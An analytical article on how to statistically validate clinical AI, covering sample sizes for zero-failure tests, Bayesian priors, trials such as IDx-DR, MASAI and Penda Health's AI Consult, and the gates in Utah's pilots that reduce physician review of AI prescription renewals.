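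The same study describes a difficulty in assessing any system that acts. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome doesn't show whether it needed to brake. Similarly, if software starts a patient on antibiotics and the patient recovers, the recovery doesn't show that there was an infection. Researchers have to work out what would have happened without the action, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations don't allow for mistakes in doing so.

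### Starting from a prior belief

A hospital usually wants to know how likely the software is to be safe, which the methods above don't answer. Bayesian methods do, but they require a prior, a statement of how probable each failure rate seemed before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *n* clean cases, the probability that the next *m* are also clean is:

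(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 1,000 cases without a failure, the chance that the next 1,000 are also free of failures is 1,001/2,001, or about 50%. For the next 100 it is 91%, and for the next 10,000 it is 9%. To be 95% sure that the next 1,000 will be free of failures, a hospital would first need about 19,000 cases without one. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the same result for software that runs continuously. After any period without failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting as long again.

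The uniform prior is very pessimistic, although it looks neutral, because it gives a 50% chance that the software fails in more than half of all cases. If earlier experience counts as another 1,000 clean cases, the chance that the next 1,000 are clean rises to 67%. But when the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and a developer can choose one that makes the software look more reliable.

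Conservative Bayesian inference limits this freedom. An assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and is least favourable to the software. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor gives a target failure rate, *ε*, and the probability, *θ*, that the software already meets it. After *n* clean cases, the lowest probability that the failure rate is below a looser limit, *p*, is:

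*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

If the limit on the failure rate is 0.1% and the target is 0.01%, an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the software meets the target needs 830 test cases without a failure to reach 95% confidence that its failure rate is within the limit. One who is 50% sure needs 3,270, and one who is 10% sure needs 5,710. The classical figure of 2,995 is therefore too low for a sceptic. These figures assume that good software only just meets the target and bad software only just exceeds the limit, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart.

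A failure adds many more required test cases under this method than under the classical one. Once a failure has occurred, the least favourable assumption is that good software would be almost perfect, which makes the failure strong evidence that the software is bad. If the assessor thinks that no system could have a failure rate below 0.001%, one failure raises the requirement from 830 cases to about 5,400. The classical requirement rises only from 2,995 to 4,742.

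The least favourable prior depends on the claim, so the one for a claim about the failure rate differs from the one for a claim about the next 1,000 cases. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the wrong one produces overly optimistic results. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 formula applies to claims about future cases. With 90% prior confidence that the failure rate is 0.01% or less, and 1,000 cases already completed without a failure, the chance that the next 1,000 will also have no failures is at least 88%.

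That figure is reliable only if the 90% is. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose last *n* products all met their targets. If we initially know nothing about the developer's methods, the probability that the next product succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so 90% would require eight successes out of eight. All eight products would also have to be similar to the new one, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between software products. I expect few developers of clinical AI have such a record, so a hospital should be suspicious of a *θ* of 90% unless other strong evidence supports it.

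### The argument that testing cannot be enough

In 1993 two papers argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish the very low failure rates required of some software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once every 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

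Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because frequent faults appear first and each later one takes longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who claims extreme reliability after a feasible amount of testing must have been almost convinced of it beforehand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic systems, also recognises that statistical tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

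Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on injuries.

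*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that estimates in the billions of miles rely on a normal approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The figure of 275 million miles doesn't use this approximation, since it comes from the formula for a test with no failures. However, it leaves out what people know about the car before the test. Zhao and colleagues included that knowledge using conservative Bayesian inference. The figure fell to 69 million miles for an assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, and rose to 476 million for one who was only 10% sure.

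### How far the argument applies to medicine

For many clinical tasks, testing can provide enough evidence. A failure-rate limit of 0.1% or even 0.01% is mild by aviation standards, and collecting 30,000 cases is feasible, since the Norwegian breast-screening study had more than a million examinations. Littlewood and Strigini themselves gave surgery as an example of work in which people fail so often that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

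Another advantage of image-reading software is that it can be tested much faster than it is used. Butler and Finelli accepted that this is possible for systems that receive few inputs in use. They calculated that testing a system with one input a month, at a tenth of a second per test, would take only 16 days. A computer can work through 30,000 stored scans in a day or so, but somebody still has to establish the right answer for each one. At five minutes per case, that would take an expert 2,500 hours, and some diagnoses need a biopsy or years of follow-up. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that even when simulated tests are easy to run, assessors are left unsure whether they can trust whatever judges the answers. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit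 depends on the system and the evidence available.

The argument becomes much stronger when the failure is severe and rare. Injury to the bile duct during keyhole removal of the gallbladder is an example. Surgeons are supposed to cut the cystic duct, which leads to the gallbladder, but sometimes mistake the main bile duct for it. An analysis of 252 such injuries, cited by Cosma and colleagues, attributed 97% primarily to a visual illusion rather than poor technique. An injured patient may need repeated operations and can die. Major injuries occur in about 0.15% to 0.36% of operations, and broader definitions that include bile leaks give 0.4% to 1.5%.

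Suppose a developer wants to show that software which directs the operation causes major injuries less than 0.15% of the time. 1,996 operations without a major injury would be enough. But software exactly as safe as the better surgeons would have only a 5% chance of achieving this, and software twice as safe only a 22% chance. To give software that is twice as safe about an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need some 13,000 operations, with no more than 12 injuries allowed. If results cluster by hospital with a design effect of 3, the number of operations rises to 39,000. These would have to be real operations on patients, since replaying old videos can't show what the software's advice would have led a surgeon to do.

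No such evidence exists yet. Of the 39 studies that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 were at the offline or internal testing stage, and only one followed a system after deployment. That study measured how surgeons carried out the operation, not how patients fared, and none of the 39 showed a reduction in bile duct injuries. The software in these studies also assists surgeons rather than replacing them.

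Counting a more common event that precedes the injury, such as the software identifying the wrong duct, reduces the number of operations needed. If 5% of these errors led to an injury, an injury rate of 0.15% would correspond to an error rate of 3%, and 99 operations without such an error would show that errors were rarer than that. This test is useful for finding bad software early, but it is much weaker as proof of safety, because the 5% would come from operations in which a surgeon could notice the mistake before cutting. Without the surgeon, 50% of errors might lead to an injury, and the same 99 operations would then be compatible with an injury rate of 1.5%. Surgeons also disagree about whether a video shows the anatomy clearly enough to cut safely, so the reference standard is less certain for the more common event than for the injury.

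Testing before release probably cannot include enough operations to establish a limit on deaths. Showing that the death rate is below one per 100,000 operations would require about 300,000 operations without a death. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) list three options when tests cannot show that a system meets its requirement: keep it out of use, release it with limited confidence that it meets the requirement, or set a less strict requirement at first. They regarded the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. If a hospital chooses it, patients should know that the evidence supports only the less strict requirement.

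## Trials before release

Sample-size calculations assume that someone will notice when software fails during a test, but whether anyone does depends on the test's design. Developers usually test first on stored data and then on live patients, and a few finish with a randomised trial.

### Stored data

The cheapest test is to run the software on past cases it was not trained on. A developer can compare two versions on the same images and see which diseases each one misses. But archives tend to leave out blurred images and patients without a definite diagnosis, so the software often performs better in these tests than it would in a clinic.

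IDx-DR is software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported that it had a sensitivity of 87% in primary care, whereas an almost identical system had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. The software therefore missed about four times as large a share of diseased patients in the clinic as its near-identical counterpart had in the laboratory. One reason was that the reference standards differed. In the laboratory, experts had judged disease from the same photographs as the software, so disease outside the frame could not count as a miss. In the clinic, the experts' photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's.

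Stored data from other hospitals are a harder test, because the software may depend on features specific to the hospitals that supplied its training data. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model for predicting sepsis that hospitals were already using when researchers tested it on external data. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

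### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the software processes patients' data as it arrives, but the clinicians treating those patients don't see its outputs. Blurred images and missing records occur as often as they will in the hospital's routine use, and the trial can show whether results arrive too late to be useful. Patients face little risk because their care doesn't change.

Finding out which of the software's outputs were wrong is difficult. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and that the software and the doctors each miss 6 of them, including 4 that both miss. Ordinary care will reveal only the 54 cancers that the doctors found. The software flagged 52 of these, so its sensitivity appears to be 96% when it is 90%. Giving every patient the reference test avoids this error. A cheaper option is to test a random sample of the patients whom both the software and the doctors cleared,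 but a small sample will probably contain none of the four shared misses.

Researchers running a silent trial also need a rule for what to do when the software flags a cancer that a doctor has dismissed, since withholding the finding could harm the patient. A silent trial of any length can't show what clinicians and patients will do once they see the outputs.

### Clinicians with and without the AI

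In a reader study, clinicians judge cases with and without the AI's help, which shows whether they catch its errors or copy them. Researchers can deliberately include many cases the AI got wrong, which makes a small study informative but unrealistic. In the study of 60 mammograms described earlier, the AI had missed a cancer in 14. In ordinary screening, a radiologist may read hundreds of mammograms between such misses and be less alert to them.

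*Augmentation or erosion?* also reports a randomised comparison in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The 92% is not an estimate of how GPT-4 would perform unsupervised, because whoever wrote the cases had already taken the history and picked out the relevant findings. In a clinic, somebody has to do that before the model can answer.

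### The IDx-DR trial

A prospective accuracy study enrols patients under a fixed protocol, runs the software as it would run in practice and gives every patient the reference test. The trial that led to IDx-DR's authorisation used this design. It had no precedent, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never authorised an autonomous diagnostic system.

Between January and July 2017, ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. Existing staff at the practices, who had never photographed an eye, took the patients' eye photographs after four hours of training. IDx, the company that made the software being tested, paid for the trial and consulted the FDA on its design. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to it and to the results until the data were final.

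Partway through the trial, the practices began to look for patients with high blood sugar to find enough people with the disease. Of the 319 participants recruited this way whose results could be analysed, 32% had more than mild disease, compared with 19% of the other 500. The statisticians corrected the specificity for this change in the mix of patients.

For the reference standard, expert photographers dilated each participant's pupils, took wide-field photographs and scanned the retina in cross-section. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results. Staff at the practices didn't see whether the software had detected disease either, so this was also a silent trial.

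The trial tested whether sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, and was planned on the assumption that the true values were 85% and 82.5%. The observed sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and the specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Abràmoff and colleagues wrote that sensitivity exceeded 85%, but only the estimate did; the interval extends low enough that the software could miss 18 of every 100 people with the disease. The software flagged all 16 participants with the most advanced form, but with so few patients, the upper bound on its miss rate for that form is 17%.

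These figures exclude 33 participants whose photographs the software rejected for poor quality, 10 of whom had the disease. If those 10 count as misses, sensitivity falls from 87.4% to 83.2%. If the practice refers everyone without a result to an eye specialist, sensitivity rises to 88.0%, but specificity falls from 89.5% to 86.3% because the 23 without the disease are referred too. Another 40 participants had no completed reference grading. Even if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, still above the required 75%.

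The FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, in 2018. Because no clinician interpreted the photographs for the software, its trial provides direct evidence about unsupervised use, but only for this disease. The software did not flag 6 of the 11 participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. In *Finding a Safe, Efficacious, and Ethical Path Through the Development Process*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char define autonomous AI in healthcare as AI whose creator assumes medical liability, but it is unclear whether that liability would cover such omissions.

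### Eye screening after the trial

Results in practice depend heavily on how staff take the photographs. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the software on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital, and only 63.4% received a result. Staff could not obtain images for 10.5%, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%. The German protocol did not allow staff to retake rejected photographs or dilate the pupils. The American trial allowed both, and 96.1% of participants received a result, though almost a quarter needed dilation.

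If the German hospital had referred every patient without a result and everyone the software classed as having moderate or severe disease, a specialist would still have had to see 472 of the 875 patients, or 54%. Practice with the camera also affected how many photographs the software rejected. When a medical student took the photographs, it rejected 46.9% on the first day and none on the fourth, but 18.8% after a break of 196 days.

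Among patients with a result, IDx-DR rated the disease as more severe than an ophthalmologist did in 41.0% of cases and less severe in 4.8%. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but they lead to unnecessary referrals. Some of the higher ratings may have been correct, because the reference standard was an examination by one ophthalmologist. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such examinations found only 33%, 34% or 73% of the disease that expert graders found in photographs.

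According to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, the sensitivity of IDx-DR in a Dutch study was between 79% and 91%, depending on how the graders defined disease. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt, another autonomous system, had a sensitivity of 95.7% in 30,405 consecutive eye screening episodes in England. The same paper also describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in which autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye check to 100%, a benefit that an accuracy study can't measure.

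### Randomised trials and MASAI

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the AI, so any difference larger than chance can explain comes from the AI and how staff use it. Researchers can also measure patients' health outcomes, but they often choose measures that take less time to collect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients that tested software that highlights growths during colonoscopy. The software raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the gain was in adenomas smaller than 10 mm, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people later developed cancer.

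MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, came closer to measuring outcomes for patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI, which chose whether one or two would read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported how many women had interval cancers, found between screening rounds. The table combines their results with the detection rates given in *Augmentation or erosion?*

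| Outcome (95% confidence interval) | Reading with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found years later, and others might never have caused symptoms. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

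In MASAI, at least one radiologist read each mammogram. The trial therefore supports using software to choose lower-risk mammograms for one radiologist to read instead of two, but it does not show what would happen if no radiologist read them.

### A worked non-inferiority margin

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it had to show only that screening with AI wasn't worse than the usual reading by more than a margin fixed in advance. For the rate of interval cancers, the margin was 20%. The group whose scans were read by two radiologists had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the margin allowed up to 2.11 in the AI group, or 35 more per 100,000 women.

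The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed because the upper limit was below 1.20, the trial's margin of 20%. Relative to a rate of 1.76 per 1,000 women, the confidence interval runs from 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 32 more. With a margin of 15%, the AI would not have passed on the same data.

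When the outcome is rare, a trial with a small margin must be very large. If the two methods were equal, a trial the size of MASAI would have about a 25% chance of meeting the 20% margin. An 80% chance would require about 540,000 women, or about 2 million for a 10% margin. MASAI met its margin because the observed rate was 12% lower with AI.

Using a margin repeatedly can also lower standards. Suppose a hospital adopts a system that is almost 20% worse than the original standard of care, then replaces it twice, each time with a system that is almost 20% worse than the one it was compared with, its predecessor. The rate of interval cancers could rise by 73%, from 1.76 to 3.04 per 1,000, although each system had passed its trial. Comparing each new system with the original standard of care would prevent this.

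### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health's clinics in Kenya have run a randomised trial of AI Consult, a tool that uses the language model GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes in the background. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to acknowledge a red one before continuing. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent a child home. She instead referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

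*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients did better on average when clinical officers used the tool. Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care but are not doctors. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had seen the advice for one patient might use it for the next. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

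Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. Both the unadjusted and adjusted differences could be due to chance.

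The trial's result seems less encouraging than that of *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the earlier study in which clinicians made fewer errors with the same tool. Employees of OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, co-wrote that study but not the trial report. Still, both results may be right. Reviewers in the earlier study judged errors from the clinical notes, and the notes also improved in the trial, where the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI. Many primary care patients recover even when their treatment is poor, so fewer errors in the notes may not visibly reduce treatment failures.

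The clinical officers made every decision, so the trial doesn't show how the model would perform alone, but some of its data are concerning. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs behind red alerts and rated 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and another 11 as unsafe and inappropriate. Software that acted on its own advice would have put all 42 into effect. The review covered only red alerts, so it also left out every case in which the model should have raised one and didn't.

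The officers were not a reliable check either. They followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284 cases.

### Why trials miss rare, severe failures

Researchers usually choose a trial's size to detect a change in a fairly common outcome, so the trial may record very few of the most serious outcomes. In Kenya, 14 patients in the AI group died or were hospitalised, compared with 17 in the other group. The odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data don't rule out the AI group having almost twice the odds of death or hospitalisation. Independent reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool, which is reassuring, although reviewers may not recognise harm that occurs because the tool fails to give an alert.

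If the tool's advice killed one patient in 10,000, there would be a 63% chance that none of the 4,693 patients in the AI group would die from it. But Penda's clinics record more than 1,000 visits a day, so using the tool for every visit would cause about 36 deaths a year. Six patients (0.06%) died during the trial. Against that background rate, researchers would need about a million patients in each group to detect one extra death in 10,000 by comparing death rates.

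An average can also hide severe failures, however large the trial. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate was that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. At that rate, it would prevent 50 among 10,000 patients. If it also caused five deaths in that group, a trial that counted deaths together with other treatment failures would record 45 fewer failures, and the tool would appear successful. Researchers should therefore report each severe failure separately, with an expert review of every case.

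Stored data can fill some of this gap. A clinic may see only a few children with meningitis in a year, but a developer can run software on 1,000 past cases. This could reveal a dangerous fault before any patient is exposed to it, though it wouldn't show how many deaths the software would cause.

### How much evidence authorised devices have

Many authorised devices have never had a published trial on live patients. Daniels (2024), in *Almost half of FDA-approved AI medical devices*, reported on research into 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. The researchers found retrospective validation for 144 (28%), prospective validation for 148 (28%) and randomised trials for 22 (4%). They found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%), though some of the manufacturers may have run tests without publishing them.

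These shares may have changed since 2024, because the number of authorised devices has roughly doubled. *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now exceeds 1,000. Research on new systems is also concentrated at the early stages. Of the 39 studies of gallbladder-surgery software mentioned earlier, Cosma and colleagues found that only eight used later or external data and only six tested the software during operations.

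### The ethics of trials of autonomous AI

Nichol and colleagues asked a panel of 14 experts how the usual ethical principles of clinical research should apply when software acts alone. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, consider the group's answers and then try to agree. Their example was a trial of autonomous eye screening for young people with diabetes. Of the panellists, 12 answered open questions, 10 rated the resulting statements and 13 joined a final meeting.

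Under the recommendations, researchers should disclose what data they used for training and validation, and check for bias and existing health inequities before deployment. They should test performance in different clinical settings, compare the AI with existing care, involve clinicians and patients, and obtain informed consent. They should also consider the cost and whether people can get treatment after a positive result.

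Whether screening helps can depend on access to treatment. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. If 50 out of 100 people with the disease visit an ophthalmologist who detects 73% of cases, about 37 get a diagnosis from someone who can arrange treatment. If all 100 have an autonomous test with 87% sensitivity, 87 get a positive result, but they still have to see a specialist. If fewer than about 42% of them do, the more sensitive test leads to fewer people being treated. One panellist asked whether researchers may simply record how many children attend or have a duty to make appointments for those who don't.

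Sullivan points out that the panel was small, entirely American and focused on one disease, so its recommendations may not work for software that treats patients, or for countries that pay for care differently. Ten people rated the statements, and eight votes were enough for a consensus. Michael Abramoff, who co-wrote the study, also led the IDx-DR trial. The panellists were divided over whether testing clinical AI differs much from testing any other treatment.

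A larger panel would probably endorse mostly the same topics, so Sullivan's other criticism seems more important. Terms such as "bias assessment" let researchers decide, possibly after seeing the results, how large a difference between groups is too large. Sullivan wants protocols to set that threshold in advance and state what will happen if the difference exceeds it, such as restricted use or no deployment. Each site would also have to document, before enrolling anyone, that it has room for the patients the software refers.

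### Trials of systems that keep changing

The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of the Transpara software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* later compared versions on stored mammograms and found that version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. For interval cancers, MASAI's primary outcome, the figures were 44.5% with version 2.1 and 45.0% with version 1.7. A hospital that buys the newer version is relying on a trial of an older one, and a new trial would take years.

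Dynamic deployment, proposed in 2025, would let a system keep changing during its trial. Researchers would evaluate the model together with its users and their workflow, improve it using feedback from live care, and monitor the results continuously. Penda's staff did something similar on a small scale when they kept adjusting AI Consult during the first phase of the 2025 study. In earlier testing, they had found that acknowledging one red alert could set off another, a fault they could not have found by testing on old notes.

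The main weakness is that evidence about one version may not apply to the next. If 3,000 cases without a failure are spread evenly over ten versions, each version has only 300. The upper bound on each version's failure rate is then 1%, rather than the 0.1% for a single version tested on all 3,000. Pooling the cases is justified only if no update made the software worse, which the trial is partly meant to test.

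Updates can also look more successful than they are. Developers are most likely to change a system after a run of failures, and if the run was partly bad luck, results tend to improve whether or not the change helped. Cases that developers used to correct a fault can't serve as an independent test of the correction. Updates complicate consent too, because a patient may agree to take part based on results from a version the trial no longer uses. Sullivan recommends that ethics committees specify which changes require new tests or updated consent information.

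Researchers could reduce these problems by freezing each version for a set period, testing it on cases its developers have never seen and running it silently before it affects care. Autonomous systems present a further difficulty. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that in eye screening they gain speed and reach but lose continual feedback. To replace that feedback, a hospital would have to pay experts to check a sample of cases.

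## Reducing human review in stages

Trials before release leave some doubt about how a system will perform, so a regulator or hospital may remove human review gradually. At first a clinician checks every output before it takes effect, then checks outputs afterwards, and later checks only a sample. Before each change, the system's results have to meet a condition, called a gate. Utah is running several pilots of this kind and has published enough about them for outsiders to work out what passing each gate proves.

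### How the Utah pilots work

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules so that companies can test AI products. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there for $4 each. Patients prove their identity, photograph the old label or pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. The software also checks Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions. It then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

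The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out the stages in its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025. Physicians review the first 250 patients' prescription renewals before the pharmacy receives them, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

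A second company, Legion Health, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Its software has to escalate any patient who is pregnant or shows signs of suicidality, mania or severe side effects. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions are issued and must agree with the software in more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after issue and must agree in more than 99%. After that, a random sample is reviewed each month.

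Doctronic's agreement lists measures to track, including the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree, but sets no value that any of them must reach. In April 2026 the state told the medical licensing board that Doctronic had to show "consistent safety" before leaving the first stage, but it again gave no figure.

Press reports also differ from the agreement on how many cases physicians review first. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, and Medical Economics (2026) both reported that physicians would review the first 250 cases in each drug class. Under the agreement, they review the first 250 patients "processed through the system", and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, describes the requirement the same way. The signed text has no separate rule for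 each class, though the state may have adopted one later, since the office's director can amend the plan in writing.

The difference matters because the list covers 192 drugs in at least nine classes. Reviewing 250 cases per class would take at least 2,250 reviews, whereas 250 patients overall would average little more than one per drug. Four of the drugs prevent blood clots, and if requests were spread evenly, about five of the 250 patients would be taking one of them. Even if the software handled all five correctly, its failure rate for those drugs could be as high as 45%.

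### What the gates can prove

If physicians find nothing wrong in 250 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of disagreement is about 1.2%. But Legion's first gate requires only more than 98% agreement, which allows up to four disagreements in 250 cases, for an upper bound of 3.6%. The second gate allows up to nine in 1,000, for an upper bound of 1.6%.

The table shows how often software would pass, depending on how often physicians would disagree with it in the long run.

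| True rate of disagreement | Passes the first gate | Passes the second gate | Passes both |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 1.5% | 68% | 7% | 5% |
| 3% | 13% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The two gates together are fairly strict, but most of the strictness comes from the second, when patients are already receiving renewals that nobody has checked. If software with a 3% disagreement rate passed the first gate, we would expect about 30 disputed renewals among the next 1,000. Stopping at the tenth disagreement, when the software is already certain to fail the second gate, would cut that to about 10.

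A company that fails a gate may also want to try again with the next 250 requests. Software with a 3% disagreement rate has a 13% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 34% chance of passing at least once in three attempts and about a 50% chance in five. The rules should therefore limit the number of attempts, or require evidence that the company has fixed the cause of the failure.

### Agreement is not correctness

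These calculations concern how often physicians disagree with the software, but patients are harmed by its failures. The two rates can differ a lot, because a physician may approve an unsafe renewal. If the software makes an inappropriate decision in 3% of cases and physicians never object to a correct one, the disagreement rate will be below 3% whenever physicians approve some of the inappropriate decisions.

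| Share of failures that physicians notice | Observed disagreement | Chance of passing Legion's first gate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 60% | 1.8% | 53% |
| 34% | 1.0% | 89% |

The 60% and 34% are the shares of AI errors that clinicians caught in some of the studies described earlier. Inattentive reviewers make it much easier for bad software to pass. Reviewers can also object too often. If they wrongly dispute 2% of correct decisions, perfect software has only a 44% chance of passing.

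High agreement can also come from easy cases. If physicians would approve 99% of requests, a program that renewed everything would agree with them 99% of the time and pass the first gate nine times out of ten. It would also renew every prescription that should have been refused. But Doctronic must report agreement separately for requests its AI accepts and requests it denies, which makes this failure easier to spot.

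Errors are hardest to detect when the reviewer is missing the same information as the software. If 1% of patients have a recent blood test showing that a drug is unsafe for them, and neither the software nor the physician has the result, the two could agree on all of 1,000 renewals even though 10 were unsafe.

### What Doctronic's results show

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They judged 69% of the AI's escalations appropriate.

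Some of the patients in the 9% could probably have had their renewals once a physician had seen the missing results, so not all of these cases should be counted as mistakes. But the software had recommended renewal without those results. If the rate stayed the same in the second stage, about 90 of 1,000 renewals would go to a pharmacy before a physician asked for more information.

Before the pilot, Doctronic had told the state that its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. That implies four mismatches and an upper bound of 1.8% on the mismatch rate, far below the 9% in the pilot. The earlier figure came from a different task, so it poorly predicted how often physicians would accept a renewal.

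Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that Doctronic has also claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events. It is unclear how the company calculated the 97%. The figure may cover a later period, or treat requests for more information differently. In the May data, physicians agreed with 91 of 100 recommendations. If six of the other nine were set aside as undecided, agreement would rise to 91 out of 94, or 97%, with no change in the software. Doctronic would fail Legion's first gate with either figure.

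All these results came from physicians who worked for Doctronic. They had a reason to want the pilot to succeed, and they reviewed recommendations that the AI had already made, though neither fact means they were biased. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later data covering January to September, which the radio station KUER published on 22 October. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. This is hard to reconcile with the 72% in the May results unless the two figures count different things. Many patients may have given up or failed an eligibility check before the AI made a recommendation.

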